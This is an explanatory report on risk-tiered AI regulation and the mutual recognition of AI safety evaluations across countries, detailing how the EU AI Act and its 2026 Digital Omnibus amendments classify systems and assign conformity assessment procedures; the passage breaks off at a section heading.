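# Risk-tiered testing of AI systems and the mutual recognition of safety evaluations across countries

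## Risk tiers, safety tests and recognition: the basic terms

Many governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by sorting products into legal categories based on risk and requiring more testing and oversight in the higher ones. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a leading example. AI products cross borders easily, but each set of rules has its own tests and officials, so a company that has passed an assessment in one country may have to go through a similar one in the next. The alternative is recognition, where the second country accepts some of the first country's assessment findings. Governments have long had such arrangements for goods like telecommunications equipment. Whether they can work for AI depends on what exactly the second country would accept, and most of the terms for describing this come from product safety law.

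### From a law to a decision

In risk-based regulation, a law sets risk tiers, which are legal categories that determine a developer's duties. An assessment produces evidence on whether the developer has met those duties, and an authority uses that evidence to decide whether the product may go on sale or remain on sale.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, trace this chain through EU law. The Act bans some systems outright, requires a formal assessment of high-risk systems before sale, and allows the rest onto the market without one. For most of the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including hiring and education, the developer carries out the assessment alone. The last step, an authority's look at the evidence, may therefore come only after the system is in use.

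Countries can disagree about any step in checking that a product is safe, even one as simple as a toaster. *Trade, Testing and Toasters* (McDaniels and Karttunen, 2016), a World Trade Organization (WTO) working paper, compares how three imaginary countries check the same toaster. In Country A, an accredited laboratory tests samples and issues a certificate. Country B regards toasters as low-risk and accepts the manufacturer's own declaration, with test results attached. Country C has poor electrical infrastructure and a record of household accidents, so it requires tests in domestic laboratories designated by its regulator, plus an inspection and audit of the factory. The technical rules for toasters could be identical in all three countries, but because the risk differs, the documents that satisfy Country B would not be enough for Country C.

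### Systems and models

AI laws regulate both systems with an intended use, such as software that ranks job applicants, and general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can write code, draft letters and answer chemistry questions, and other companies build products on them.

Laws usually tier AI systems by use, because the harm depends on what the output is used to decide and for whom. A method that could harm people when it ranks job applicants would be harmless if it ranked holiday photographs. The AI Act applies this logic even within the areas it lists as high-risk, such as employment. Jacobs and colleagues explain that a system in a listed area can escape the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence the decision.

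This approach does not work for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot list the uses in advance. Lawmakers have to base the tiers on the model or the company instead. Capability is the criterion closest to what worries them, since a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous in any product. But nobody knows a model's capabilities for certain before testing it, and often not afterwards either. Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train the model, is a cruder measure, but the developer can count it and can estimate it before training begins. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Tiers based on developer size, for instance annual revenue, keep heavy duties away from start-ups and university groups, but size is a poor guide to the danger of any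 particular model.

The choice of threshold matters for recognition because two countries with different thresholds will not agree on which models need a test. In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a 2024 report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Howell and Ifayemi made agreement on thresholds an early priority. They argued that the right safety measures depend on what the models can do, so agreeing on thresholds should make it easier to align the other requirements.

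The applicant-ranking system may run on a general-purpose model from another company, in which case each company has its own duties. Evidence about the model is of limited use in judging the system. If a developer shows that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, an employer still does not know whether the software built on it marks down older applicants. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, therefore recommends different evaluations for model developers and for the companies that deploy their models.

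### Kinds of assessment

Conformity assessment is the general term for showing whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. The standard vocabulary is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the two main international standards bodies, and its definitions carry over to AI without much strain:

- Testing determines one or more characteristics by a set procedure, for example by running a thousand invented CVs through the ranking software and comparing the scores of men and women.
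- Inspection examines the thing itself and determines whether it meets the requirements, relying on professional judgement where the requirements are general.
- An audit gathers information and evaluates objectively how far someone or something meets requirements fixed beforehand, such as a company's procedures for handling complaints.
- Certification is an independent body's statement that a product, process, system or person has met the requirements.
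- Accreditation is an independent statement about the assessor: that it is competent, impartial and consistent at a specific assessment task.

An organisation that does any of the first four is a conformity assessment body. A separate accreditation body carries out accreditation. Each EU member state has only one accreditation body, which is a public authority. A notified body is a conformity assessment body that a member state has designated to carry out assessments under a given EU law.

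Who carries out the assessment also matters. In a first-party assessment, the developer checks its own product, either directly or through a consultant working under its control. ISO/IEC use "second party" for buyers and regulators, because both represent users' interests. A third-party assessor is independent of the developer and has no interest as a user of the product. Third-party assessment is normally the most credible kind, but the assessor's independence has limits. In the EU, the assessor is often a private company under contract to the developer whose system it assesses, and Jacobs and colleagues note that legal scholars have criticised the AI Act for this.

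Safety evaluations of general-purpose models only partly fit this vocabulary. A safety evaluation examines what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do, such as how much it helps a novice break into a computer network. This is testing in the ISO/IEC sense, but a conformity assessment also needs a requirement to compare the result against. Where the law sets no pass mark, the evaluation produces a finding but no certificate for another country to recognise. Much government testing of the strongest models is also not legally required. For example, the *five-step roadmap* lists voluntary testing arrangements between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and five developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI).

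### What a second country can accept

Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines *recognition* (2013) as "acknowledgement of the validity of a conformity assessment result" from another person or body. A result can be a report or a certificate. It can also be a failure, so recognition may count against a developer.

The table lists four things a second country could accept. Accepting each one takes the trust needed for the rows above it, plus more.

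| What the second country accepts | What it still does itself | What it must trust in addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw test data (inputs, outputs, logs) | Scores the outputs, compares them with its own requirements, decides | The tester ran the stated test on the stated version and handed over everything |
| Test report | Compares the findings with its own requirements, decides | The laboratory chose suitable tests, ran them well and scored them correctly |
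| Certificate | Decides whether to allow the product | The certifier judged the findings correctly, against requirements that the second country can live with |
| Decision to allow the product | Nothing before sale | The foreign authority tolerates about the same amount of risk and will act if something goes wrong |

A report gives a statistician in the second country less material for catching mistakes than the raw data does, and a certificate gives her even less. With the raw data from the applicant-ranking software, she can recompute the gap between men's and women's scores, and may conclude that the first laboratory measured it badly. The report gives her only the laboratory's figure for the gap and a description of the method. The certificate may show only that the software passed.

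Even raw data require some trust in the tester, perhaps more than it seems for AI models. The data record what the model did with the prompts and tools the tester used, so they will not reveal a dangerous ability that only a more skilful tester could have drawn out.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the body that issues a certificate is responsible for suspending or withdrawing it. A country that relies on a foreign certificate therefore continues to depend on the foreign certifier to notice later problems and act on them.

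The step from certificate to decision is the largest. A certificate is a statement about requirements, and it gives no legal guarantee by itself. Permission to sell is a choice about how much risk a society will put up with. Country A's permission for the toaster assumes Country A's wiring, and Country C would be importing that assumption along with the toaster. (The word "decision" can mislead here. ISO/IEC use it for the assessor's conclusion that a product does or does not meet the requirements, which is still at the level of the certificate.)

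### Four arrangements between countries

Harmonisation means that countries adopt the same rules, as the EU's member states have done through the AI Act.

Equivalence is a finding that another country's rules, though different, achieve the same level of protection. For example, New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The EU would find equivalence if it concluded that this rule protects applicants as well as its own requirements do.

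Mutual recognition means that each country accepts specified results of the other's assessments without repeating them. APEC (1998), the forum of Pacific Rim economies, drew up a model arrangement of this type for telecommunications equipment, which its members can choose to join.

One-sided acceptance means that only one party accepts the other's certificates. For example, a small country with no AI laboratory of its own might accept EU certificates while the EU accepts nothing in return.

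Harmonisation and equivalence are about rules, while the other two are about results, and one does not guarantee the other. The toaster can face identical rules in two countries and still need to be tested twice. Two countries can also keep different rules and recognise each other's laboratories, provided that those laboratories can test against the other country's requirements.

These terms are not fully settled. Electropedia's 2013 definition of *equivalence* covers only assessment results that give the same assurance about the same requirements, not the comparison of rules. AI policy papers often use "interoperability" instead, which can mean nearly any of the four. Howell and Ifayemi divide it into policy interoperability (how well the provisions align) and institutional interoperability (how well the institutions align, which can make mutual recognition possible).

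International trade law encourages countries to accept each other's assessment results but does not compel them to. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in the passage that APEC quotes, members "shall ensure, whenever possible" that they accept these results even where the procedures differ, provided the importing country is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives assurance equivalent to its own. Because the importing country makes that judgement, it has considerable room to refuse.

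### The case for recognition and the main worry

The main argument for recognition is that it avoids repeated testing. The UN Economic Commission for Europe, in *Recommendation G* (2021), advises governments to help build multilateral agreements for accepting each other's results. Trade complaints suggest that checking compliance causes more friction than the rules themselves. McDaniels and Karttunen found in the minutes of the WTO committee on technical barriers for 2010 to 2014 that 102 of the 197 new complaints involved conformity assessment, and that 85% of those 102 concerned testing or certification. In 2014 fewer than a fifth of the measures that governments notified to the committee concerned assessment procedures, yet such procedures figured in more than half of that year's complaints. McDaniels and Karttunen coded the minutes themselves and call the exercise subjective, but the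 gap is large enough that some miscoding would not eliminate it.

AI companies are also unsure which frameworks and standards apply to them and which assessors to hire to check their compliance, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) report in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*. Common tests would help even if governments disagree about regulation. The *five-step roadmap* points out that a company saves money when two countries use the same evaluation, even if one requires it and the other leaves it voluntary.

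The main worry about mutual recognition is that regulators will have to accept the work of a weak assessor they would never have approved themselves. A developer that is free to choose its assessor has a reason to look for a lenient one, whose certificate would then be valid in every market in the arrangement. This is a concern even inside the EU, where all member states share the same product laws. European Accreditation (2025), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, points out that those laws do not specify which standard an assessor has to meet. Authorities in different member states may pick different standards, in which case accreditations may no longer be comparable and assessors may be less competent.

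Regulators cannot know every laboratory abroad, so they usually rely on accreditation bodies that check each other. Under European Accreditation's *EA Multilateral Agreement* (2022), the signatories accept one another's accreditation systems as equivalent and accept as reliable the reports and certificates of the assessors that each has accredited. The WTO agreement supports the same approach. ILAC's *The World Trade Organization’s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* quotes its clause on the "adequate and enduring technical competence" of the foreign assessor, for which accreditation can serve as proof. The regulator must still trust the foreign accreditation body to tell a good laboratory from a bad one, and for AI that body needs someone who can recognise a poor safety evaluation.

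## How the EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk

Under the AI Act, the provider determines a product's risk tier, which sets the requirements a test report from abroad would have to cover. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Companies outside the EU must do this too. Article 2, in the marked-up text of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that sells into the EU. It also covers providers that don't sell there if people in the EU use their systems' output. The article exempts purely military and national security systems and those developed solely for scientific research.

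The Commission proposed the scheme in 2021, with different rules for unacceptable, high and limited risk, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the procedure described below includes those changes.

### Banned practices

The provider starts with Article 5, which bans ten practices. They include manipulating people into seriously harmful decisions, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

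Most of the bans apply only under specific conditions, which a provider has to check. The Act bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime if it relies solely on profiling or personality traits, but allows it to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime. It bans social scoring only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that happens in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

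### Products and their safety components

A system that gets past Article 5 may still be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. EduVerse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the consolidated text of Article 6(1), which sets two conditions, and both must hold:

- The AI system is a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts.
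- That product needs a third-party conformity assessment under its own law before it goes on sale.

The AI Act relies on earlier judgements about which products are dangerous. If legislators had already decided that a type of lift or medical device needed checking by an outside body, the AI that keeps it safe is classed as high-risk.

A safety component is a part that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property.

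Annex I has two sections. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Section B covers sectors such as cars and aviation, where an AI system can be classified as high-risk but most of the AI Act does not apply to it. The high-risk requirements apply to these systems only when the EU writes them into the sector's own law.

### The listed uses and the exception

Software that is not part of a regulated product can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists such uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named in each area count. The list includes credit scoring and tools for influencing how people vote, for example, but not financial fraud detection or tools for organising a campaign's logistics.

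Article 6(3) makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. A provider can use it only if the system does at least one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, looks for patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. *Article 6* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the definition of profiling from EU data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work, health or reliability. A good part of Annex III therefore falls outside the exception, because many of the listed uses consist of evaluating individuals.

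A provider that relies on the exception does not need anyone's approval, but it must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give authorities the documentation if they ask.

### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 adds duties to inform people, which have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must design systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, and AI-written texts on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. The European Commission (2026) explained when it announced its guidelines on the article that standard editing, such as spelling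 correction, is exempt.

These duties apply in addition to those of the other tiers, so a high-risk system that interacts directly with people has to meet both sets of requirements. Diagrams often show them as a tier below high-risk, which is misleading.

The Act places almost no duties on providers and deployers of the remaining AI systems. Like all others, they must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

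### Four products

The table takes four products through the steps. The medical example is a component that calculates the dose in an insulin pump.

| Step | Software that ranks job applicants | Spam filter | Dosing component in an insulin pump | Remote biometric identification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned? (Article 5) | No | No | No | Live police use in public places: yes, with three exceptions. Other uses: generally no |
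| Regulated product or safety component? (Article 6(1)) | No | No | Yes, and the pump needs a third-party assessment | No |
| Listed use? (Annex III) | Yes, recruitment | No | Already high-risk | Yes, biometrics |
| Exception? (Article 6(3)) | No, because ranking is profiling | Not needed | Not available, as it covers only Annex III | Hard to claim |
| Duty to inform? (Article 50) | Only with an added feature such as a chatbot | No | No | No |
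| Result | High-risk | No duties beyond staff AI literacy | High-risk | Banned or high-risk, depending on the use |

The ranking software cannot avoid the high-risk classification, even if a human recruiter makes the final decision. Under the European Commission's (2026) draft guidelines on Article 6, as summarised on the legal site Mondaq, human involvement does not affect the classification because it does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. A tool that only converted CVs into a common layout could probably use the exception for narrow procedural tasks. A tool that read applicants' emotions from video interviews might be prohibited under Article 5.

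If the spam filter's maker sold its text classifier to employers for screening out weak job applications, the classifier would be high-risk even if its code hadn't changed.

The insulin pump's dosing component is a safety component, whatever the manufacturer calls it, because a wrong dose can kill. A component that only recommended tutorial videos to the patient would not be one. For software that is itself the medical device, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans, classification depends on whether the device needs a third-party assessment, not on whether the software is a safety component.

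Remote biometric identification means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Police may do this live in public places only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

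The ban covers police use of such a system, not its sale. It does not cover searching recorded footage or a supermarket's matching of customers' faces against a watch list, though data protection law may well forbid the supermarket's practice. The system is high-risk in all these cases. A system that unlocks a phone by recognizing its owner's face is not high-risk, because Annex III excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

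### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The European Parliament adopted its position by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

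It moved those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, mainly because preparations were late. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards on how providers can comply, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and the Commission had missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on what counts as high-risk. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause.

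The Commission wanted a flexible start. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a history of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the duties would have begun within six or twelve months of the Commission confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates. In the recitals, the European Union justifies the delay at length but gives little reason for the dates themselves beyond legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays.

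Fixed dates help providers plan, since they have to schedule design work and perhaps book an assessor long before the duties begin. Under the Commission's plan, the exact date would have depended on a future Commission decision, which in turn depended on standards bodies that were already behind. The missed guidelines probably did not increase confidence in that plan. The drawback of fixed dates is that the duties start even if the standards are not ready, and providers would then have to show compliance without them.

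The Omnibus also clarified a grace period. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. An applicant-ranking program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the requirements for years. Software changes often, so much will depend on which changes authorities regard as significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

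Two new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and the other on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans cover systems built for these purposes. They also cover systems from which anyone could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical modification, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to generate such material.

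The new definition of "safety component" is narrower, but perhaps less so than it sounds. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the added wording requires a safety function to be part of the system's intended purpose. AI that only serves convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts, but a component whose failure would endanger health and safety still does, whatever its purpose. A further change excludes products that need a third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

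Machinery moved from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. A manufacturer of AI-controlled industrial robots will therefore mostly deal with the EU's Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to that regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws in Section A (Cuatrecasas report), but the final text moves only machinery.

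For the remaining products in Section A, the Omnibus created something close to an equivalence procedure within EU law. If a product law already protects people at least as well as a given AI Act requirement, the Commission can limit that requirement, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The procedure compares only EU laws, but the Commission will have to work out how to tell whether two differently worded AI requirements protect people equally well, which is also the hard part of judging a foreign law.

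### The case for tiering by use, and the objections

Tiering by intended use is fairly predictable. The provider states the intended use in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation, so a company can determine its tier before it builds anything. Tiering this way is also proportionate, because the maker of a spam filter does not pay for an assessment designed for recruitment software. But predictability depends on knowing what the categories mean, and the EU has been slow to clarify them. The draft guidelines appeared only in May 2026, and the compliance firm Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

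The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, provided Parliament and the Council do not object. This partly answers the objection that a fixed list will miss new uses. However, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. A dangerous use in a ninth area would need a new law. Such a law can pass quickly. The ban on "nudification" apps was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025, but the Council and Parliament added it in March 2026, and it was law by July. In that case the legislators were already considering a suitable bill, which will not always be true.

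The list also doesn't deal well with systems that have no particular purpose. An employer can paste fifty CVs into a general chatbot and ask for a ranking, although the chatbot's provider never intended it for recruitment. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid this obligation with a sentence in its terms of use. The employer would then struggle to fulfil its duties without information it could get only by contract. The new ban on intimate images avoids this problem because it also covers what a system can foreseeably do, and legislators could extend that approach to other serious harms. This would make the rules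 somewhat less predictable, since providers would have to guess what others might do with their products.

Self-classification is a more serious weakness. The provider decides whether its system is high-risk, and saves money by deciding that it is not. Defenders can point out that authorities may demand the written reasoning, that breaches of most duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and that the profiling rule removes the exception in many of the most important cases. Approving every classification in advance would also require far more officials than the member states have, since they were late even in setting up the authorities.

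These are fair points, but they hold only if an authority knows which systems to look at. The Omnibus made that harder by no longer requiring a provider that uses the exception to summarize its grounds in the database entry. A provider that believes its system is not on the list at all does not have to register or document anything under Article 6. A mistaken or dishonest classification of that kind would probably be discovered only through a complaint or an incident.

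The last objection is that the Act never measures risk. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the sorting procedure calculates neither. A bakery's tool for ranking twelve job applicants is in the same tier as a platform that ranks millions. The best reply is that nobody has trustworthy figures for how often a new kind of software will harm people, or a common scale for comparing a wrong insulin dose with an unfair job rejection. If the law required a calculation, the provider would do it and would have an incentive to choose optimistic numbers. When the Commission amends Annex III, it must consider the severity of harm, the number of people affected and how easily the harm can be reversed. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage the risks of their particular system.

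So the EU weighs risk for whole categories of use, mostly before any particular product exists. That seems defensible for a law that thousands of companies have to apply by themselves. But it means the EU has no risk score for a product that another country could compare with its own. The two can compare only their lists of uses and the duties attached to them.

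## How high-risk systems are assessed in the EU

Before the first sale, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets a fixed set of requirements. Article 43 of the AI Act sets out how the provider does this and whether anyone outside the company checks the result. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider assesses the system itself, without an outside check.

### What the system has to meet

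Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements. For software that ranks job applicants, they amount to roughly this:

- Risk management (Article 9): the provider works out what could go wrong, for instance that the software marks down people with career breaks, takes measures against it and tests whether they work.
- Data (Article 10): the training and test data must suit the purpose and represent the people concerned, and the provider must look for bias in them.
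- Technical documentation (Article 11): a file on the design, data and tests lets an authority judge whether the system complies.
- Logging (Article 12): the system automatically records events, so that someone can later trace what it did.
- Transparency (Article 13): instructions tell the employer what the software can and cannot do.
- Human oversight (Article 14): a recruiter must be able to understand the scores, overrule them and stop the system.
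- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the software must perform consistently, cope with errors and resist tampering. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can count as compliance with the cybersecurity part.

Article 17 also requires the company itself to have a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing and changing its products, and for monitoring them after sale.

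None of these articles sets a pass mark. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so someone has to decide what level is appropriate for, say, a system that ranks job applicants.

### Three procedures

The procedure depends mainly on why the system is high-risk, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page shows. The table includes the changes that the Digital Omnibus made in July 2026.

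| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body review (Annex VII) | Procedure of the product law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who uses it | All listed uses except biometrics; biometrics if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Biometrics if standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them; otherwise optional for biometrics | Products such as medical devices, lifts and toys |
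| What goes in | The provider's own procedures and technical documentation | The same, plus access to data and, as a last resort, to the model | The product law's documents, plus the AI Act's |
| Who judges | The provider | A notified body | Usually a notified body, sometimes the manufacturer |
| What comes out | Declaration of conformity, CE marking | Certificate, then declaration and CE marking | Any certificate the product law prescribes, then declaration and CE marking |

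The provider states in the declaration of conformity that the system meets the requirements, and puts the CE marking on the product to indicate the same thing. The provider does both even after an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues point out that neither protects the provider from liability if the product is defective.

### Internal control

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, which fits on half a page, sets out three checks for the provider to carry out. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks that its design process and its monitoring plan for the AI system match the documentation.

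Providers in education, employment, credit scoring, law enforcement, migration and the other non-biometric areas of Annex III must use this procedure. The maker of the ranking software can still hire an outside laboratory, but the laboratory's conclusion has no formal role under Article 43. A foreign test report on hiring software cannot replace an EU assessor's report, because the EU does not require one. The provider can only add the foreign report to its own file as evidence.

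There are decent reasons to let providers assess their own systems. They know the systems best, few outside assessors have the right skills, and waiting for certificates would delay products that are mostly harmless. The obvious drawback is that the person who signs the declaration works for the company that wants to sell the system. Jacobs and colleagues add that a notified body would return to audit the company's procedures, whereas Annex VI requires only a single check, so a provider that stops following its procedures a year later may go unnoticed.

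The Commission can extend the notified body review to other listed uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. There will be little evidence on how well internal control works until some time after December 2027, when the duties for listed uses begin. The capacity condition is somewhat circular, since an assessment body has little reason to hire experts on recruitment software while no law requires their work.

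### Review by a notified body

Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice and must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. This stops a provider from applying to several bodies at once and keeping the most favourable result, but not from choosing a lenient body in the first place.

The notified body decides whether the provider's quality management system satisfies Article 17 and reviews the technical documentation of each AI system. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data when its task requires this. It can demand further evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

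A notified body can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity and submitted a reasoned request. An assessor could therefore certify a facial recognition system without ever examining the model's parameters.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and lists the conclusions and any conditions. If it fails, the provider gets detailed reasons. If the training data are the problem, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body periodically audits the provider's procedures and may test the system again during these audits.

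A market surveillance authority (a public body that checks products on sale) acts as the notified body for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for assessing systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, with some exceptions, including regulated products. The Commission must delegate these assessments to notified bodies, which the provider pays.

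Mandatory review of biometric systems by a notified body may be temporary. Once harmonised standards cover all the requirements, a provider that follows them can choose internal control instead, even for remote identification of people in a crowd. The AI Act would then not require any provider of a listed system to use an outside assessor, as long as biometric providers follow the standards.

### Products with their own assessment rules

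An insulin pump already goes through an assessment under the Medical Devices Regulation. The AI Act adds its requirements to that assessment to avoid a second one. How the AI component is assessed therefore depends on decisions that legislators made about products such as pumps, lifts or toys, often before they had AI in mind.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, tried to establish what those decisions were. They used the AI Act and the product laws in Section A of Annex I to draw up a table with every assessment procedure down one side and every relevant product category across the top. A cross marks each procedure a manufacturer may use, and numbers on the crosses show which procedures are alternatives and which belong together.

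Most of these product laws draw on a common set of modules, labelled A to H. The two laws on medical devices have their own procedures.

| Module | What happens | Outside assessor required? | Audit of quality management? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The manufacturer checks design and production itself | No | No |
| B | An assessor examines the design or a specimen (the "type") | Yes | No |
| C | The manufacturer ensures that production matches the type approved under B | Not for C itself, but for B | No |
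| D | An assessor audits quality assurance in production | Yes | Production |
| E | An assessor audits the checks on finished products | Yes | Final checks only |
| F | An assessor checks products against the approved type | Yes | No |
| G | An assessor checks an individual unit | Yes | No |
| H | An assessor audits quality assurance from design to final testing | Yes | Full |

Some modules have variants. H1, for instance, adds an examination of the design to H, and Annex VII of the AI Act is largely a copy of H1. Manufacturers can often choose which modules to use. For a safety component in a lift, they can use B with random product checks, B with E, or H alone.

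Every module appeared at least once in the table, but H1, the closest match to what legislators designed for AI, was rarely available. Jacobs and colleagues base three main criticisms on this.

The most serious problem is the rule that a product without a mandatory third-party assessment is not high-risk, even if AI performs a safety function in it. The product laws mostly did not account for the possibility that adding AI could make a product more dangerous. For example, medical software custom-made for one patient can belong to the highest risk class, because doctors use it for decisions that could cause death, and still need no outside assessment unless it is an implant. The AI in it is then also exempt from all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act.

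Some product laws, such as the one on toys, drop the outside assessment if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. On a literal reading, the AI Act would then no longer treat the AI in the toy as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argue against this reading because Article 43 sets conditions for these manufacturers, which would be pointless if their products could never be high-risk.

They also object that a manufacturer using modules B, C, F or G could avoid any audit of its quality management. A single examination reveals little about a system that keeps learning or that nobody can fully predict, so an assessor needs to know how the company notices and handles changes in the system's behaviour. They argue this without measurements, and their employer accredits the bodies that would do the auditing. The argument still seems right, at least for systems that change in use. For a fixed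 model with a narrow task, thorough product testing probably matters more than a quality management audit.

### What the final Omnibus changed

Jacobs and colleagues submitted their paper before the Omnibus became law, and it discusses only the Commission's proposal. The adopted text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), resolves some of their criticisms but not others.

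The final Article 43(3) largely closes the gap in quality management by requiring an assessment of the provider's procedures, the AI Act's extra checks on technical documentation, and periodic audits. The proposal would have added the assessment of procedures but removed the documentation checks. Jacobs and colleagues warned that under module H an assessor could then approve the organisation without examining the AI itself.

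The text also supports their reading on standards. It states that manufacturers of high-risk products can still choose their assessment procedure, including one based on harmonised standards, which makes sense only if products assessed that way can be high-risk. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirm that these manufacturers need not involve a notified body, and Article 43 allows this only if the standards or equivalent specifications also cover all the AI Act's requirements. It is less clear who would audit the manufacturers' quality management, since the newly added parts of Annex VII describe work done by a notified body.

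The gap for custom-made medical devices remains, because the Omnibus kept the condition that a product must need a third-party assessment.

Jacobs and colleagues had described the Machinery Regulation as a partial remedy because it requires outside assessment when machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. Machinery is now in Section B of Annex I, so the procedure in Article 43 no longer applies to it. But the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must cover quality management and monitoring after sale.

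### When a system needs a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", whether the modified system is for sale to new customers or stays with its current user. In the definition reproduced by Osborne Clarke, this is a change that is made after the system has gone on the market or into service, that the original assessment did not foresee, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

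Suppose the provider of the ranking software retrains it every month on recent applications. The retraining does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it and described the expected changes in performance in the technical documentation. Adapting the software to select employees for redundancy does count as a substantial modification.

Under Annex VII, the provider has to tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough. Under internal control, the provider decides alone how to treat the change. For software updated weekly, these judgements may matter as much as the first assessment, and a country that accepted a foreign declaration would be accepting them too.

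### Who may act as a notified body

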